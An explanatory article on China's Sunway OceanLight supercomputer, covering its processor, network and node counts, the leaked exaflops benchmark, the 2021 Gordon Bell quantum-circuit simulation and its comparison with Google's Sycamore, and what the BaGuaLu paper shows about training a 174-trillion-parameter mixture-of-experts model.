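# The Sunway OceanLight Supercomputer and the BaGuaLu Claim of 174-Trillion-Parameter Training

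## What is OceanLight, and how is anything known about it?

OceanLight is a Chinese supercomputer that runs on Chinese processors and has operated since about 2021. It was one of the first machines to pass one exaflops, a billion billion arithmetic operations per second. Its predecessor, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in June 2016 on the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. OceanLight has never appeared on the list because its operators have never entered it. It became famous through two research papers. One described a simulation of a quantum circuit and won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize, the best-known award in supercomputing. The other, "BaGuaLu" (2022), reported the capability to train AI models of up to 174 trillion parameters.

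Much of what outsiders know about OceanLight comes from papers about programs run on it, because researchers normally include a paragraph or two describing the hardware. The rest comes from conference talks and leaks to the trade press. In these papers, researchers call the machine the "new generation Sunway supercomputer" or "New Sunway". The names OceanLight and Oceanlite come from talks and press reports.

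According to *MD Simulation of Hundred-Billion-Metal-Atom Cascade Collision on Sunway Taihulight* (2021), the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology (NRCPC) built TaihuLight, and the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, hosts it. The trade publication The Next Platform, in *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech*, credits NRCPC with OceanLight too and places the machine at the Wuxi centre. Histories of the Sunway line also name the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, in Wuxi, as a designer of earlier Sunway chips, but the institute's exact role in OceanLight is unclear.

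OceanLight's location is uncertain. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on large machines, gives it as "(maybe) Qingdao", a port some 500 kilometres north of Wuxi, and cites a press report on a 2021 conference talk. *Over 300 experts discuss further use of exascale supercomputing in marine exploration* (Xie, 2017) reports that Qingdao's national marine laboratory hosted a forum on exascale computing in April 2017. This interest in exascale computing makes Qingdao a plausible site, but it doesn't show that OceanLight is there.

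### How to read a speed figure

FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) measures how many additions and multiplications a computer does each second on numbers with a fractional part. A petaflops is 10^15 operations per second, and an exaflops is 10^18. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing the number format. FP64 stores each number in 64 bits and keeps about 16 decimal digits, FP32 keeps about 7, and FP16 about 3. Many physics simulations need FP64, while neural networks can do much of their work in FP16. Mixed-precision programs do most of the computation in a short format and use a longer one for the parts that need more precision. Many chips do several times more operations per second in FP16 than in FP64, so the same machine can have two very different exaflops figures.

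Peak performance is the hardware's theoretical maximum speed, calculated by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the clock speed and the operations per clock cycle. Real programs run slower, largely because the units spend time waiting for data. Sustained performance is the speed measured on an actual program. The TOP500 ranks machines by their sustained speed on LINPACK, a benchmark that solves a huge dense system of linear equations in FP64. LINPACK does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory, so it suits machines with fast arithmetic and slow memory. TaihuLight sustained 93 petaflops on it, 74% of its 125.3-petaflop peak.

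HPCG, a companion benchmark, is a less forgiving test. It solves a sparse system (one whose equations each involve only a few of the unknowns), and its speed depends mostly on memory. *Enabling and Scaling the HPCG Benchmark on the Newest Generation Sunway Supercomputer* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2021) reports that a version heavily tuned for OceanLight reached 5.91 petaflops on 42 million cores, about 0.4% of the FP64 peak. Dropping some of the benchmark's rules and no longer storing the matrix in memory raised the speed to 27.6 petaflops, still under 2% of the peak. Calling OceanLight "exascale" is therefore fair for some programs but badly misleading for others.

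### The processor and the network

Each node of OceanLight is one SW26010-Pro processor with its own memory. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021), the paper on the prize-winning simulation, describes the layout. The chip has six core groups. In each, one managing core directs the work, and 64 simpler computing cores in an 8-by-8 grid do nearly all the arithmetic. That makes 65 cores per group and 390 per chip. (Counts of 384 leave out the managing cores.) Each computing core has 256 kilobytes of fast local memory and can exchange data directly with the others in its grid. Each group also has 16 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which delivers 51.2 gigabytes per second, so the whole node has 96 gigabytes of ordinary memory delivering 307.2 gigabytes per second.

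The Next Platform, drawing on the BaGuaLu paper, puts the chip's peak at 14.03 teraflops (trillions of operations per second) in FP64 and 55.3 in FP16. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (Guo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives 13.824 and 55.296. The FP64 figures seem to differ because only the higher one includes the chip's six managing cores. Each computing core works on 512 bits at a time, or eight FP64 numbers, and a combined multiply-and-add counts as two operations, so the core does 16 operations per clock cycle. At the 2.25 gigahertz that The Next Platform reported in 2023, 384 computing cores give exactly 13.824 teraflops. If the six managing cores also do 16 operations per cycle, at their reported 2.1 gigahertz they add 0.2 teraflops, which brings the total to 14.03.

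The sources disagree more about FP32. The Next Platform gives the same speed as for FP64, while Lockwood lists both that figure and one about twice as high. Guo and colleagues report 439 petaflops in FP32 as 32.3% of peak on 98,304 nodes. This implies a peak of about 13.8 teraflops per node, which favours the lower figure.

The chip's memory bandwidth is low relative to its computing speed. In the time it takes to fetch one FP64 number, an SW26010-Pro could in theory do about 365 operations, compared with about 180 for TaihuLight's processor. According to a comparison by Zhu and colleagues, the ratio doubled because the new design raised peak speed 4.5 times but memory bandwidth only 2.25 times. This is why OceanLight performs so poorly on HPCG. Dense matrix multiplication, the main work in training neural networks, reuses its data far more, so limited bandwidth slows it less.

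The Next Platform states that Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest chip foundry, makes the SW26010-Pro with a 14-nanometre process, compared with 28 nanometres for the TaihuLight chip. It names no source for this. The claim is plausible for a Chinese-made chip of that date, when the leading foundries were already at 5 nanometres, but there is much less evidence for it than for the core counts, which several research teams report independently.

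The network joins nodes into supernodes of 256, and all the nodes within a supernode can communicate at full speed. The links between supernodes have less bandwidth. Guo and colleagues give the ratio as 256 to 48, or 16 to 3, so if all 256 nodes in a supernode send data outside it at once, each gets 3/16 of its full bandwidth. This barely slows a program whose nodes communicate mostly with their neighbours, but it does slow one like BaGuaLu, in which every node must send data to every other node.

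### The leaked benchmark

The claim that OceanLight had passed an exaflops on LINPACK first became public through a leak. In late October 2021, The Next Platform's "Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?" reported that someone had run the benchmark on the machine that March, with a peak of 1.3 exaflops, a sustained 1.05 exaflops and a power draw of 35 megawatts. These should be FP64 figures, since LINPACK is an FP64 benchmark. The anonymous source was based in the United States and, according to the outlet, well informed about China. In a November follow-up, The Next Platform added that it had first heard of exascale results in April, off the record, from a contact at a Chinese facility who was unhappy that so much engineering work would go unrecognised.

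David Kahaner, founder of the Asian Technology Information Program, was the first named source for the figures. He presented them in November 2021 at SC21, the field's main annual conference. Data Center Dynamics reported that he too gave 1.3 exaflops peak and 1.05 sustained. Parts of his slides became public through a Twitter post, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers*.

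The matching numbers could come from two independent confirmations or from a single rumour. Kahaner seems to have had his own contacts, because his figures for Tianhe-3, a second Chinese exascale machine, were higher than The Next Platform's, and he said he had learned them two days before. HPCwire, another trade publication, also said that several sources had corroborated his main details. This makes outright invention unlikely, but none of these people published the benchmark output, which a TOP500 submission would have put on record.

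The speeds are reasonably consistent with other evidence. A sustained 1.05 exaflops out of 1.3 is 81% of peak, which is somewhat higher than TaihuLight's 74% but not unusual for LINPACK. The power figure of 35 megawatts is harder to accept. It implies 30 gigaflops per watt, exactly the minimum that Chinese planners had set for their exascale machines, as TOP500's *China Spills Details on Exascale Prototypes* reported before OceanLight existed. Fugaku, the Japanese machine that led the TOP500 in 2021, managed about 15 with more advanced 7-nanometre chips. NRCPC may have doubled that efficiency with an older process, or the 35 megawatts may have been a design target that somebody passed on as a measurement.

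### How many nodes?

Multiplying the chip's peak performance by the number of nodes provides a way to check the leaked figure without relying on an anonymous source. BaGuaLu ran on 96,000 nodes, which at 14.03 teraflops each gives 1.35 exaflops, close to the leaked 1.3. The quantum simulation used 107,520 nodes, which gives 1.51 exaflops.

Other papers give different processor counts. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* and *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), a study of ageing reactor steel, both give 107,520. *Scaling Graph Traversal to 281 Trillion Edges with 40 Million Cores* used 103,912 processors. *Towards Exascale Computation for Turbomachinery Flows* (2023) gives only "over 100,000".

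| Source | Nodes | What the number counts | FP64 peak at 14.03 teraflops per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaGuaLu, as reported by The Next Platform | 96,000 | the run | 1.35 exaflops |
| Guo and colleagues | 102,400 | the machine (their run used 98,304) | 1.44 exaflops |
| *Scaling Graph Traversal to 281 Trillion Edges with 40 Million Cores* | 103,912 | the run | 1.46 exaflops |
| *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* | 107,520 | the largest run | 1.51 exaflops |
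| *Unfolding an Atomistic World* | 107,520 | the machine | 1.51 exaflops |
| Zhu and colleagues | 108,960 | the run; they describe the machine as having "over" this number | 1.53 exaflops |

The size of a run is only a lower bound on the size of the machine, so most of these numbers are compatible. Two are hard to reconcile: 108,960 nodes in 2021 and 102,400 for the whole machine in 2025. The operators may have retired some nodes or held them in reserve, or Guo and colleagues may have described only the part open to users; 102,400 nodes is exactly 400 full supernodes. Two installations of different sizes would also explain both the node counts and the two candidate cities, but that is a guess. The figures for the machine's size differ by only about 6%, too little to change any conclusion about what it can do.

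If the machine had a peak of 1.5 exaflops, it is unclear why two informed people gave the leaked figure of 1.3. The benchmark run in March 2021 may have come before the last cabinets were in place. Tianhe-3's figures similarly rose between October and November 2021 because the earlier ones described an unfinished system. If OceanLight was also unfinished when it was tested, Kahaner was repeating an eight-month-old result, and the complete machine would score higher than 1.05 exaflops.

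The Next Platform has suggested more than once that OceanLight could be much larger than any paper shows, with 160 or even 200 cabinets and an FP64 peak of 2.3 to 3 exaflops. It called the early versions hunches. Its later argument relied on a talk at the SC23 conference in 2023 about a mixed-precision version of LINPACK, which ran at 5 exaflops on 40 million cores. The outlet inferred 2.5 exaflops in FP64, which assumes that the lower-precision format is twice as fast as FP64, but on this chip FP16 is four times as fast. Forty million cores are about 102,600 nodes, with an FP16 peak of 5.7 exaflops, so the machine described in the papers could have produced the SC23 result.

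### Why the operators kept quiet

Nobody in a position to know has explained the silence on the record. The Next Platform asked the heads of supercomputing at national laboratories in the United States, Japan and Europe, who were baffled by it and attributed it to politics. The outlet acknowledged that it had not confirmed any single reason. The motives discussed below are conjecture, though some of the facts behind them are well established.

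The best-documented of those facts is an American export restriction. Exporters need a licence to send goods covered by US export rules to foreign organisations on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) added seven Chinese entities, effective 8 April 2021: the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center, Sunway Microelectronics, and Tianjin Phytium Information Technology, whose processors Tianhe-3 uses. The bureau's stated reason was that they had bought American goods for work that helps the Chinese armed forces, the country's "destabilizing military modernization efforts", or its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The bureau reviews licence applications for them with a presumption of denial. The notice does not mention OceanLight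 or any benchmark, and neither NRCPC nor the Jiangnan institute is among the seven.

Chinese reticence about supercomputers began before the April 2021 sanctions listing, if HPCwire's account is right. HPCwire reported that in 2019 Chinese operators provisionally submitted two systems of roughly 260 and 315 petaflops to the TOP500, either of which would have taken first place, and withdrew them before publication. The Next Platform thought the trade war was probably a large part of the reason for the secrecy, and a newly sanctioned centre might understandably avoid publicity that could bring further sanctions, but the 2021 listing would not explain the earlier withdrawals.

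Some of The Next Platform's sources suspected a motive closer to pride. The United States was about to finish Frontier, which was expected to score around 1.3 exaflops on LINPACK, so a Chinese record might have lasted only months. Frontier missed the November 2021 list, where OceanLight's 1.05 exaflops would have easily beaten Fugaku's 0.44, but the Chinese side probably did not foresee the delay. The outlet also reported a theory, which it called a bit "out there", that China stayed away to make the list less valuable.

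Chinese researchers lifted some of the secrecy at SC23, where they presented details of the machine and its processor. An unnamed Chinese computer scientist told Peng (2023) that it was not the country's most powerful. OceanLight is still missing from the TOP500 ranking, where its leaked score would put it sixth or higher. According to TOP500 (2026), the list of 16 November 2026 has the same top ten as in June, when only five systems exceeded one exaflops. The machine in first place, LineShine, belongs to the Shenzhen centre in China, which was added to the Entity List on the same day as the Wuxi centre, so being on the Entity List does not by itself explain OceanLight's absence.

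## What did the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize simulation show?

A 14-member team won the prize on 18 November 2021 for simulating random quantum circuits on OceanLight. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua researchers awarded 2021 ACM Gordon Bell Prize* (2021), the members came from Tsinghua, the Wuxi supercomputing centre, Zhejiang Laboratory in Hangzhou and a quantum research centre in Shanghai. Their paper, *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap*, reports a very high computing speed on one circuit and a very short running time on another. The speed is good evidence of how OceanLight's processors perform. The running time is harder to interpret, because OceanLight didn't do quite the same task as the Google quantum chip it was compared with.

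### Google's claim

Quantum computers store information in qubits, each of which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing n qubits takes 2^n complex numbers, called amplitudes, one for each possible string of n bits. Measuring the qubits gives a single bitstring, whose probability is the squared magnitude of its amplitude. In random circuit sampling, researchers apply a random sequence of operations (gates) to the qubits, measure them, and repeat the process many times. The task has little practical use, but a quantum chip can do it directly, while an ordinary computer has to calculate the probabilities.

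In 2019 Google ran this task on its Sycamore chip, using 53 qubits and 20 cycles, or layers of gates. *Quantum Supremacy Using a Programmable Superconducting Processor* (Martinis and Boixo, 2019) reports that the chip took 200 seconds. Google estimated that the world's fastest supercomputer at the time, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, would need 10,000 years for a similar output.

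Sycamore's output was one million bitstrings, and most of them were noise. Google measured their quality with a score called cross-entropy fidelity:

F = 2^n × (average ideal probability of the sampled bitstrings) − 1

A perfect device scores 1, and one that outputs random strings scores 0. Sycamore scored about 0.002, so its million strings carried roughly as much signal as 2,000 perfect samples mixed with random strings. An ordinary computer can therefore match Sycamore's score by producing 2,000 perfect samples and filling in the rest with random strings.

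Google based its estimate of 10,000 years on the best algorithms it knew of, and IBM researchers immediately disputed it. They proposed storing all the amplitudes on Summit's disks, which they thought would cut the time to a few days. LaRose (2024), in *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage*, points out that nobody has run that calculation.

### How the simulation works

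Storing all 2^53 amplitudes takes about 70 petabytes, and the 107,520 OceanLight nodes in the run had only about 10 petabytes of memory between them. The Sunway team instead used a tensor network to calculate selected amplitudes without storing the whole quantum state.

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, so a matrix is a tensor with two. The program turns each gate into a small tensor, with two indices for a one-qubit gate and four for a two-qubit gate. Where one gate's output is another's input, their tensors share an index. Contracting two tensors means multiplying their matching entries and summing over the shared index, as in matrix multiplication. If the program fixes the output bits to a particular bitstring and contracts the whole network, the result is a single number, the amplitude of that bitstring.

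The intermediate tensors can be far too big for one node, so the program uses slicing. It picks an index that can be 0 or 1, contracts the network once for each value, and adds the two results. Each sliced index doubles the number of tasks but makes the largest tensors smaller. *Redefining the Quantum Supremacy Baseline With a New Generation Sunway Supercomputer* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper from an overlapping team, describes cutting the Sycamore network into 2^22 slices for a run in FP32. That is about 4.2 million slices, or 39 per node. The slices are independent until the final addition, but slicing too much makes the nodes repeat a lot of work.

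The order of contraction also greatly affects the amount of arithmetic. When multiplying two large matrices and a vector, for example, starting with the vector takes much less arithmetic than multiplying the matrices first. The team used a search program, CoTenGra, to look for a good order, and scored each candidate on its total arithmetic and how well it would keep the processors busy. For Sycamore, the search cut the arithmetic by a factor of about a million compared with a poor order.

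The last step was to use FP16 where the resulting errors were acceptable. For a second test circuit, a 10×10 grid of qubits with 40 main layers of gates, the team first ran a small part of the calculation to find where lower precision reduced accuracy most. The program then rescaled numbers during the run to keep them within FP16's narrow range, and discarded any slices with numbers still outside it. For Sycamore, the program stored numbers in FP16 but did the arithmetic in FP32, which halved the data to move without lowering the precision of the arithmetic.

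### Two circuits with very different speeds

The paper's exaflops figures come from the 10×10 circuit, and the 304 seconds comes from the Sycamore circuit.

| Circuit | FP32 speed | Share of FP32 peak | Mixed-precision speed | Share of FP16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 qubits | 1.2 exaflops | 80% | 4.4 exaflops | 74.6% |
| Sycamore | 60.4 petaflops | 4.0% | 102 petaflops | 1.7% |

For the 10×10 circuit, the team merged the layers of gates into a flat grid of tensors whose indices each take 32 values. Contracting these tensors is mostly dense matrix multiplication, which suits OceanLight's processors. The best contraction order that CoTenGra found might have needed only a tenth of the arithmetic, but the grid method still finished sooner because it kept the processors busier. The simulation did run at 4.4 exaflops, but with a method that does far more arithmetic than necessary.

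That method doesn't work for Sycamore, whose two-qubit gates effectively double the circuit's depth and make the grid tensors too large. With the CoTenGra order, most steps contract a huge tensor with a tiny one, so the processor does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, and memory bandwidth limits the speed. Halving the size of the stored numbers made the program 1.7 times as fast, which fits this explanation, because a program limited only by bandwidth would run twice as fast.

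### What OceanLight did in 304 seconds

The paper's main text presents the 304 seconds as a strict comparison with Sycamore. The South China Morning Post's *China’s Sunway exascale supercomputer team wins top prize* reported that OceanLight had "finished the same job" in about 300 seconds and quoted lead scientist Liu Xin as saying Google's claim "no longer holds up".

*Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* describes the result differently in an appendix to the version dated 23 November 2021, five days after the award. The team had fixed 32 of the 53 output bits and calculated the amplitudes for every combination of the other 21, which gives 2^21 amplitudes, or about two million. This took little more computation than a single amplitude, because most of the contraction is common to all of them. Chu Guo, a co-author, also described the result as two million correlated amplitudes in the abstract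 of a December 2021 talk on the paper.

These amplitudes are far more accurate than Sycamore's output, but they aren't a million independent samples, because all the bitstrings have the same values in 32 of their 53 bits. Sycamore drew from all 2^53 possibilities. Dmitry Liakh of Oak Ridge, who had worked on the Summit simulations for Google's experiment, raised this objection in comments to The Next Platform. He thought sampling the full space would take a few days on the best current estimates, or perhaps one or two days on an exascale machine.

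The appendix gives a longer time than Liakh did. At 304 seconds per perfect sample, 2,000 samples would take 608,000 seconds, or seven days. The companion paper reaches nearly the same answer with a cleaner method. It describes leaving only six bits open, calculating 64 amplitudes and drawing one sample from them, which took 440 seconds in FP32 and 276 in mixed precision. Multiplying 276 seconds by 2,000 gives 6.4 days, so the paper claims that OceanLight could do Sycamore's task "within 1 week". This total is extrapolated from one sample, which seems fairly safe because each sample is a separate job.

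The authors gave three reasons why multiplying by 2,000 may be too harsh:

- Two thousand perfect samples with known probabilities are more informative than a million noisy ones. This is true, but it doesn't make the calculation any faster.
- Feng Pan and colleagues had just claimed that a related method could produce a million uncorrelated samples for about the same cost as correlated ones.
- Even for unrelated bitstrings, a program can reuse much of the intermediate work. Other researchers had reported savings of 20 to 10,000 times on circuits of 12 to 16 cycles.

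Later work supported the last two. In 2021, though, the fair figure for OceanLight was a week, which is about 3,000 times longer than Sycamore's 200 seconds but about 500,000 times shorter than 10,000 years.

### Later simulations

Pan's group soon delivered on its claim. Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Advantage*, report that it produced about a million uncorrelated samples with a fidelity of 0.37% in about 15 hours on 512 GPUs. (Their review is less reliable on the 304 seconds, which it attributes to a single bitstring and to the method used for the 10×10 circuit.)

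In a 2022 follow-up, *Verifying quantum supremacy experiments with multiple amplitude tensor network contraction*, the Sunway team (Liu, Chen and colleagues) calculated exact amplitudes for three million bitstrings that Sycamore had produced. This took 107,520 processors 8.5 days and cost about 1.5 million yuan. At 304 seconds each, the amplitudes would have taken about 29 years, so reusing intermediate results made the calculation more than 1,000 times faster. However, the speedup would be smaller for only 2,000 samples, and the team didn't report a time for that task. The team calculated a fidelity of 0.191%, with an uncertainty of 0.058 percentage points, in good agreement with Google's estimate of 0.224%.

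A GPU cluster finally beat Sycamore on speed in 2024. In *Leapfrogging Sycamore*, Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) produced three million uncorrelated samples in 86.4 seconds on 1,432 Nvidia A100 GPUs, while Sycamore took 600 seconds to produce the same number. The cluster had less than a tenth of OceanLight's total memory bandwidth, so better algorithms must account for much of the improvement. One disputable technique was to generate about 1,000 candidates for each sample kept and favour the most likely ones, which raises the fidelity score without making the underlying simulation more accurate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this exploits a flaw in the score. Another GPU simulation, *Achieving Energetic Superiority Through System-Level Quantum Circuit Simulation* (2024), reports a roughly tenfold advantage over Sycamore in both time and energy.

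LaRose's review lists Google's 2019 claim as refuted, meaning an ordinary computer has done the task faster than the quantum chip. Google's researchers acknowledged in *Phase transition in Random Circuit Sampling* (2023) that better classical algorithms had "significantly raised the beyond-classical threshold". They moved to a harder circuit with 67 qubits and 32 cycles.

Sunway researchers have also moved on to harder circuits. In *SW-TNC*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) worked on a 60-qubit, 24-cycle circuit from the Chinese quantum processor Zuchongzhi 2.1. They reported a speed-up of more than ten times in tests on just over 1,024 nodes, but didn't simulate the whole experiment, which is still a long way off. In 2021 the companion paper estimated that one perfect sample from this circuit would take all of OceanLight about five years. A tenfold speed-up would cut that to six months, but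 the experiment's output, described in *Quantum Computational Advantage via 60-Qubit 24-Cycle Random Circuit Sampling* (2021), is equivalent to more than 25,000 perfect samples.

### Was reduced precision cheating?

Tom's Hardware made two objections shortly after the award. One was that the team had obtained its "spectacular result" by reducing the simulation's precision, which the outlet compared to cheating on a PC benchmark.

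The prize criteria that The Next Platform quotes concern innovation, peak performance, scalability and time to solution, and don't specify a number format. The team declared its use of single and mixed precision in a table at the start of the paper. Two Summit programs that used FP16, one for genetic data and one for climate images, had already won Gordon Bell Prizes in 2018.

The team tested on two circuits whether the lower precision spoiled the answer. For the 10×10 circuit, the mixed-precision result came within 1% of the FP32 result once the program had added up about 27,000 slices, and the program discarded fewer than 2% of slices because their numbers were out of range. On a shallower 10×10 circuit, 12,288 amplitudes followed the theoretical distribution in both formats. These checks are reasonable but limited, since they compare the program with itself and with a general statistical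 pattern. The companion paper provides a better test of the team's methods. It reports a million amplitudes for bitstrings from a 12-cycle Sycamore circuit, with a fidelity of 1.34%, where Google had estimated 1.4%. Badly wrong amplitudes would have given a fidelity close to zero.

Precision also made little difference to the comparison with Sycamore. In the companion paper, going from FP32 to mixed precision cut the time per sample from 440 to 276 seconds, a factor of 1.6. Counting a batch of correlated amplitudes as the whole sampling task made a difference of a factor of about 2,000. Tom's Hardware was right to be suspicious of the 304-second figure, but the lower precision it blamed had a much smaller effect than the way samples were counted.

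The outlet also asked how a machine that supposedly reached 1.05 exaflops in FP64 on LINPACK could reach only 1.2 in FP32. Many chips run FP32 twice as fast as FP64, but the BaGuaLu paper states that the SW26010-Pro runs both at the same rate, and the FP32 peak of 14 teraflops that Liu, Guo and colleagues give agrees with this. On that basis, the simulation reached 80% of peak and the leaked benchmark 81%, as one would expect from two programs dominated by dense arithmetic.

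If the higher FP32 peak in Lockwood's notes is right, the simulation reached only about 40% of peak. This would contradict the paper's efficiency figure, but it wouldn't rule out the LINPACK score, because a different program can easily use the hardware better. The simulation doesn't confirm the score either, since the team reported no FP64 speed.

### What the paper establishes about the hardware

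The paper shows most convincingly that OceanLight could run one program on 107,520 nodes and sustain 4.4 exaflops in mixed precision. The team averaged the time over three runs and counted only the operations the calculation needed. The processor's own counters gave totals 10 to 20% higher, so the published speed is, if anything, conservative. Speed rose almost in proportion to the number of nodes, from 512 to 107,520.

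That scaling was relatively easy to achieve because the nodes worked on separate slices and combined their results only at the end. The simulation therefore barely tested the network between nodes, but it does show that the processors are fast at the dense FP16 arithmetic that AI training needs.

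## Did BaGuaLu train a 174-trillion-parameter model?

BaGuaLu, a software system for training AI models on OceanLight, ran training steps on a 174-trillion-parameter model, but its authors published no evidence that the model learned anything. In its abstract, *BAGUALU* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2022) makes two claims of different strength. It says that the system "can train" models of 14.5 trillion parameters at over 1 exaflops, and that it "has the capability to train" models of 174 trillion.

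The BaGuaLu team presented its paper on 5 April 2022 at PPoPP, a conference on parallel programming. Of the 25 authors, 17 were at Tsinghua University, and three of them also belonged to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Five worked at Zhejiang Lab and three at DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research arm.

Some of the same researchers state in the Chinese abstract of *Challenges and Measures for Efficient Training of Trillion-Parameter Pre-Trained Models* (Ma, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) that they "trained" (训练了) a 174-trillion-parameter model. The English abstract says only that such a model "is proposed". The technology news site The Decoder reported more cautiously that the team had trained a 1.93-trillion-parameter model and shown that the two larger sizes were possible.

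### Where the parameters come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training repeats the same step many times. In each step, the model makes predictions about a batch of tokens, and the program measures the error, called the loss. The program then calculates a gradient for each parameter, which indicates how a small change in that parameter would affect the loss. A procedure called the optimiser uses the gradients to adjust the parameters and reduce the loss. Any model that fits in memory can go through a few such steps, but learning something useful usually takes many thousands.

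Most language models are transformers, which process tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, where tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces the single feed-forward part with many alternatives, called experts, and a small router network chooses one or a few of them for each token. If x is the list of numbers that represents a token, the layer calculates

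y = Σ pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts,

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and pᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it. Adding experts increases the number of parameters without increasing the arithmetic per token, because each token still visits the same small number of them.

In the largest BaGuaLu model, each expert consists mainly of two matrices. One expands a token's 4,096 numbers to 73,728, and the other reduces them to 4,096 again. The total follows directly:

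- 2 × 4,096 × 73,728 ≈ 604 million parameters per expert
- 604 million × 96,000 experts × 3 layers ≈ 173.9 trillion parameters

The attention parts add a negligible amount. If the router picks one expert in each layer, a token uses three experts, or about 1.8 billion expert parameters. That is 0.001% of the total, and each token needs about as much arithmetic as it would in an ordinary model with 2 billion parameters.

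Later MoE models have used a far larger share of their parameters for each token. For two Chinese models, *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion in DeepSeek-V3 and 32.6 billion out of 1.04 trillion in Kimi K2. Both do around 20 times as much arithmetic per token as the 174-trillion-parameter model. The 174-trillion-parameter model is also very shallow. By comparison, the MoE model in *M6* (Lin, Men and colleagues, 2021) had 24 layers and only 100 billion parameters. M6 was an Alibaba project, and its authors included four of the BaGuaLu team.

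### Fitting the model into memory

Training takes much more memory than storing the finished model. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on reducing this overhead, counts 16 bytes per parameter for mixed-precision training with Adam, a widely used optimiser. The weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each in FP16, and the optimiser state takes the other 12. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) divides those 12 bytes into 4 for an FP32 copy of the weight and 8 for two other values that Adam keeps.

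On 96,000 nodes, the largest model needs one expert from each of its three layers on every node. That is 1.81 billion parameters per node, which take about 29 of the node's 96 gigabytes of memory. This leaves about 67 gigabytes for intermediate results and communication, so the model's size is believable.

The 14.5-trillion-parameter model is harder to fit in memory. It has ten layers with 2,400 experts each, so a node that holds one expert per layer has to store 6 billion parameters. At 16 bytes each, they would take 97 gigabytes, slightly more than the node's entire memory.

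The team's solution was ParO, which builds on the method in *ZeRO*. With 2,400 experts per layer on 96,000 nodes, there are 40 copies of each expert. In this form of data parallelism, the copies process different tokens and then combine their gradients so that they stay identical. Instead of all 40 nodes storing the same optimiser state and doing the same update, ParO has each node store one fortieth of the state, update the corresponding weights, and send them to the others. By the same accounting, this reduces the memory needed per node from 97 gigabytes to about 26.

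### Keeping 96,000 nodes busy

Training an MoE model with copied experts requires two kinds of communication. In an All-to-All, nodes send tokens to the experts that the router chose and get the results back. In an All-Reduce, nodes holding copies of the same expert add up their gradients. OceanLight's links between supernodes are slower than those within them, so training speed depends partly on which kind of traffic has to cross between supernodes.

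BaGuaLu's MoDa layout keeps the All-Reduce inside supernodes and sends the All-to-All across them. In the team's comparison, it reached 386 petaflops, against 235 for the reverse arrangement.

A rough calculation for the 14.5-trillion-parameter model suggests that the All-Reduce gets the faster links because it moves more data. Each node has about 12 gigabytes of FP16 gradients. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* gives the data each node sends in a standard ring All-Reduce as 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradients, where N is the number of copies. With 40 copies, each node sends about 24 gigabytes per step, regardless of how many tokens it processes. The All-to-All traffic depends on the number of tokens. Sending 4,096 FP16 numbers to an expert and back, in both the forward and backward passes, comes to about 0.33 megabytes per token over ten layers. The All-to-All traffic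 would exceed the All-Reduce traffic only if each node processed more than 70,000 tokens per step, or nearly 7 billion across the machine, which is implausibly many.

Sections 4.2 and 4.3 of the paper contradict each other about where the MoE traffic goes. Only the version given here fits the model sizes. With one expert per node in each layer, even the smallest model's 400 experts won't fit in a supernode of 256 nodes, so tokens must travel between supernodes.

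SWIPE, another of the team's techniques, gives every expert an equal load. Otherwise, routers tend to favour some experts, and nodes with little work wait for the busiest one. M6 capped the number of tokens per expert and let any excess skip the expert layer, but the M6 paper reports that overloading could still be severe. Zhai and colleagues found that load imbalance still rose above 1.2 times in 2.9% of training steps, with a maximum of 2.6.

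An equal load makes training faster but doesn't necessarily make the model better. If the router's scores favor an uneven distribution, equalizing the load sends some tokens to experts that didn't score highest for them. *M6-T* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested a different balancing method, an extra penalty for uneven load. After 500,000 steps, the model trained with the penalty had a slightly worse loss than the one trained without it, 2.694 against 2.645. This doesn't show that SWIPE harms the model, but speed measurements can't rule that out.

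The last technique was to choose the number format for each layer, using FP16 where its lower precision was acceptable. This made training 92% faster than using FP32 for every layer. The gain is well short of the fourfold difference in peak speed between the two formats, as expected when some of the work stays in FP32 and the nodes also spend time on communication and memory access.

### Three models, three speeds

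The paper gives mixed-precision speeds for three models. The number of copies in the table is 96,000 nodes divided by the number of experts per layer. The last column compares each speed with the nodes' combined FP16 peak of 5.31 exaflops.

| Parameters | Layers | Experts per layer | Copies of each expert | Speed | Share of FP16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.93 trillion | 12 | 400 | 240 | 1.180 exaflops | 22% |
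| 14.5 trillion | 10 | 2,400 | 40 | 1.002 exaflops | 19% |
| 174 trillion | 3 | 96,000 | 1 | 230 petaflops | 4% |

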